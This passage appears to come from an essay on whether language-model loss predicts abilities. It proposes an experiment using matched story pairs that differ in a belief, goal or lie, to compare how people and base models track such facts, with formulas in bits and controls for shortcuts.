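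Loss is also hard to saturate. A benchmark stops being informative when every model gets nearly everything right, as happened with LAMBADA. On ordinary text, a model can keep improving its predictions until its loss gets very close to the entropy of the text. Lorica writes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and Raschka is struck by how well it still correlates with how useful models seem in practice.

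Loss is a much worse predictor of particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss values in OpenAI's series. We now know that models started to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of roughly 0.76, but only because somebody gave them the problems. Similarly, if social modelling becomes reliable at some loss value, we can learn that value only by testing social modelling separately.

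### Matched passages

A better experiment would measure loss only on words that depend on a belief, a goal or a lie. The simplest way is to write pairs of passages that differ only in one such fact, then score people and base models on the word where the difference should show.

| What differs | The two versions | Shared continuation | Likely next word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A belief | Priya had read / had not read the email moving the meeting from room 4 to room 9. | At ten she walked to room | 9 / 4 |
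| A goal | Ines wanted to sell the car / wanted to put her nephew off the car. | The brakes, she told him, were | fine / terrible |
| A lie | Leo had eaten / had not touched the cake, and told his mother he hadn't touched it. | She said she would check the kitchen camera, and Leo felt | sick / relieved |

For each pair, we can calculate how far the predictor's probabilities move with the fact that changed. For Priya, this is

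½ [log₂ p(9 if she read it) − log₂ p(9 if she didn't) + log₂ p(4 if she didn't) − log₂ p(4 if she read it)].

A predictor that gives the right room a probability of 80% and the wrong one 10% scores 3 bits. One whose probabilities don't depend on the email scores exactly zero. For example, it might favour the last room named, giving room 9 a probability of 70% and room 4 a probability of 20% in both versions. Its first guess would be right half the time, but the terms in the formula would cancel.

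The ordinary loss on these words is still necessary because the formula rewards overconfidence. A predictor that always gives the expected room 99.99% would score very well by the formula, even if authors sometimes send Priya somewhere else. If the expected room is always right, the predictor that uses the email has a loss of 0.32 bits on the two versions together, and the one with the habit has a loss of 1.42 bits.

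To avoid assuming that, the experimenters could have a separate group of writers fill in the blank without knowing what the study is about. If 90 out of 100 write that an uninformed Priya goes to room 4 and the others write room 9, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The experimenters could then estimate excess loss, which nobody can do for ordinary English. This method would give the human predictors a slight advantage, since they resemble the writers who supplied the answers. Some pairs should therefore come from newly published fiction, with one fact edited and writers supplying the word for the edited version.

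People could see two candidate words and divide 100% between them, as in the comparison game, and the researchers could rescale each model's probabilities for the same two words to add up to 100%. Each person should read only one version of a passage, because anyone who sees both will notice what changed. People are often badly calibrated, so it would also help to report both their loss and the models' loss after a calibration correction fitted on separate passages.

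Other pairs would have to rule out shortcuts. A model might have learned that "had not read" goes with the old room, so in some versions Priya should not have read the email but should have heard about the change from a colleague in the lift. Another control would replace Priya with a printed timetable that had or had not been updated since the meeting moved, and that lists the meeting in room 4 or room 9. A model that handles Priya and the timetable equally well may be tracking outdated information in general. If it handled the timetable well and Priya badly, the problem would be specific to beliefs. Moving the sentence about the email from 20 words before the blank to 2,000 words before it would show how much of any difference between people and models comes from memory.

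The reader would know about the lies in such a test, since the passage states whether Leo ate the cake. Finding undetected lies would need a different test.

The experiment doesn't have to be large. If scores vary by about 3 bits from pair to pair, 225 pairs would give an average with a standard error of 0.2 bits. The most useful models to test would be base models of several sizes from one family. The researchers could also measure each model's loss on ordinary text and look for one whose loss equals the human loss. If human-level loss were a threshold for social modelling, that model should do about as well as people on the matched passages. Small models' scores on false-belief stories suggest that it would probably do much worse. The result for a base model from 2026 is much harder to guess.
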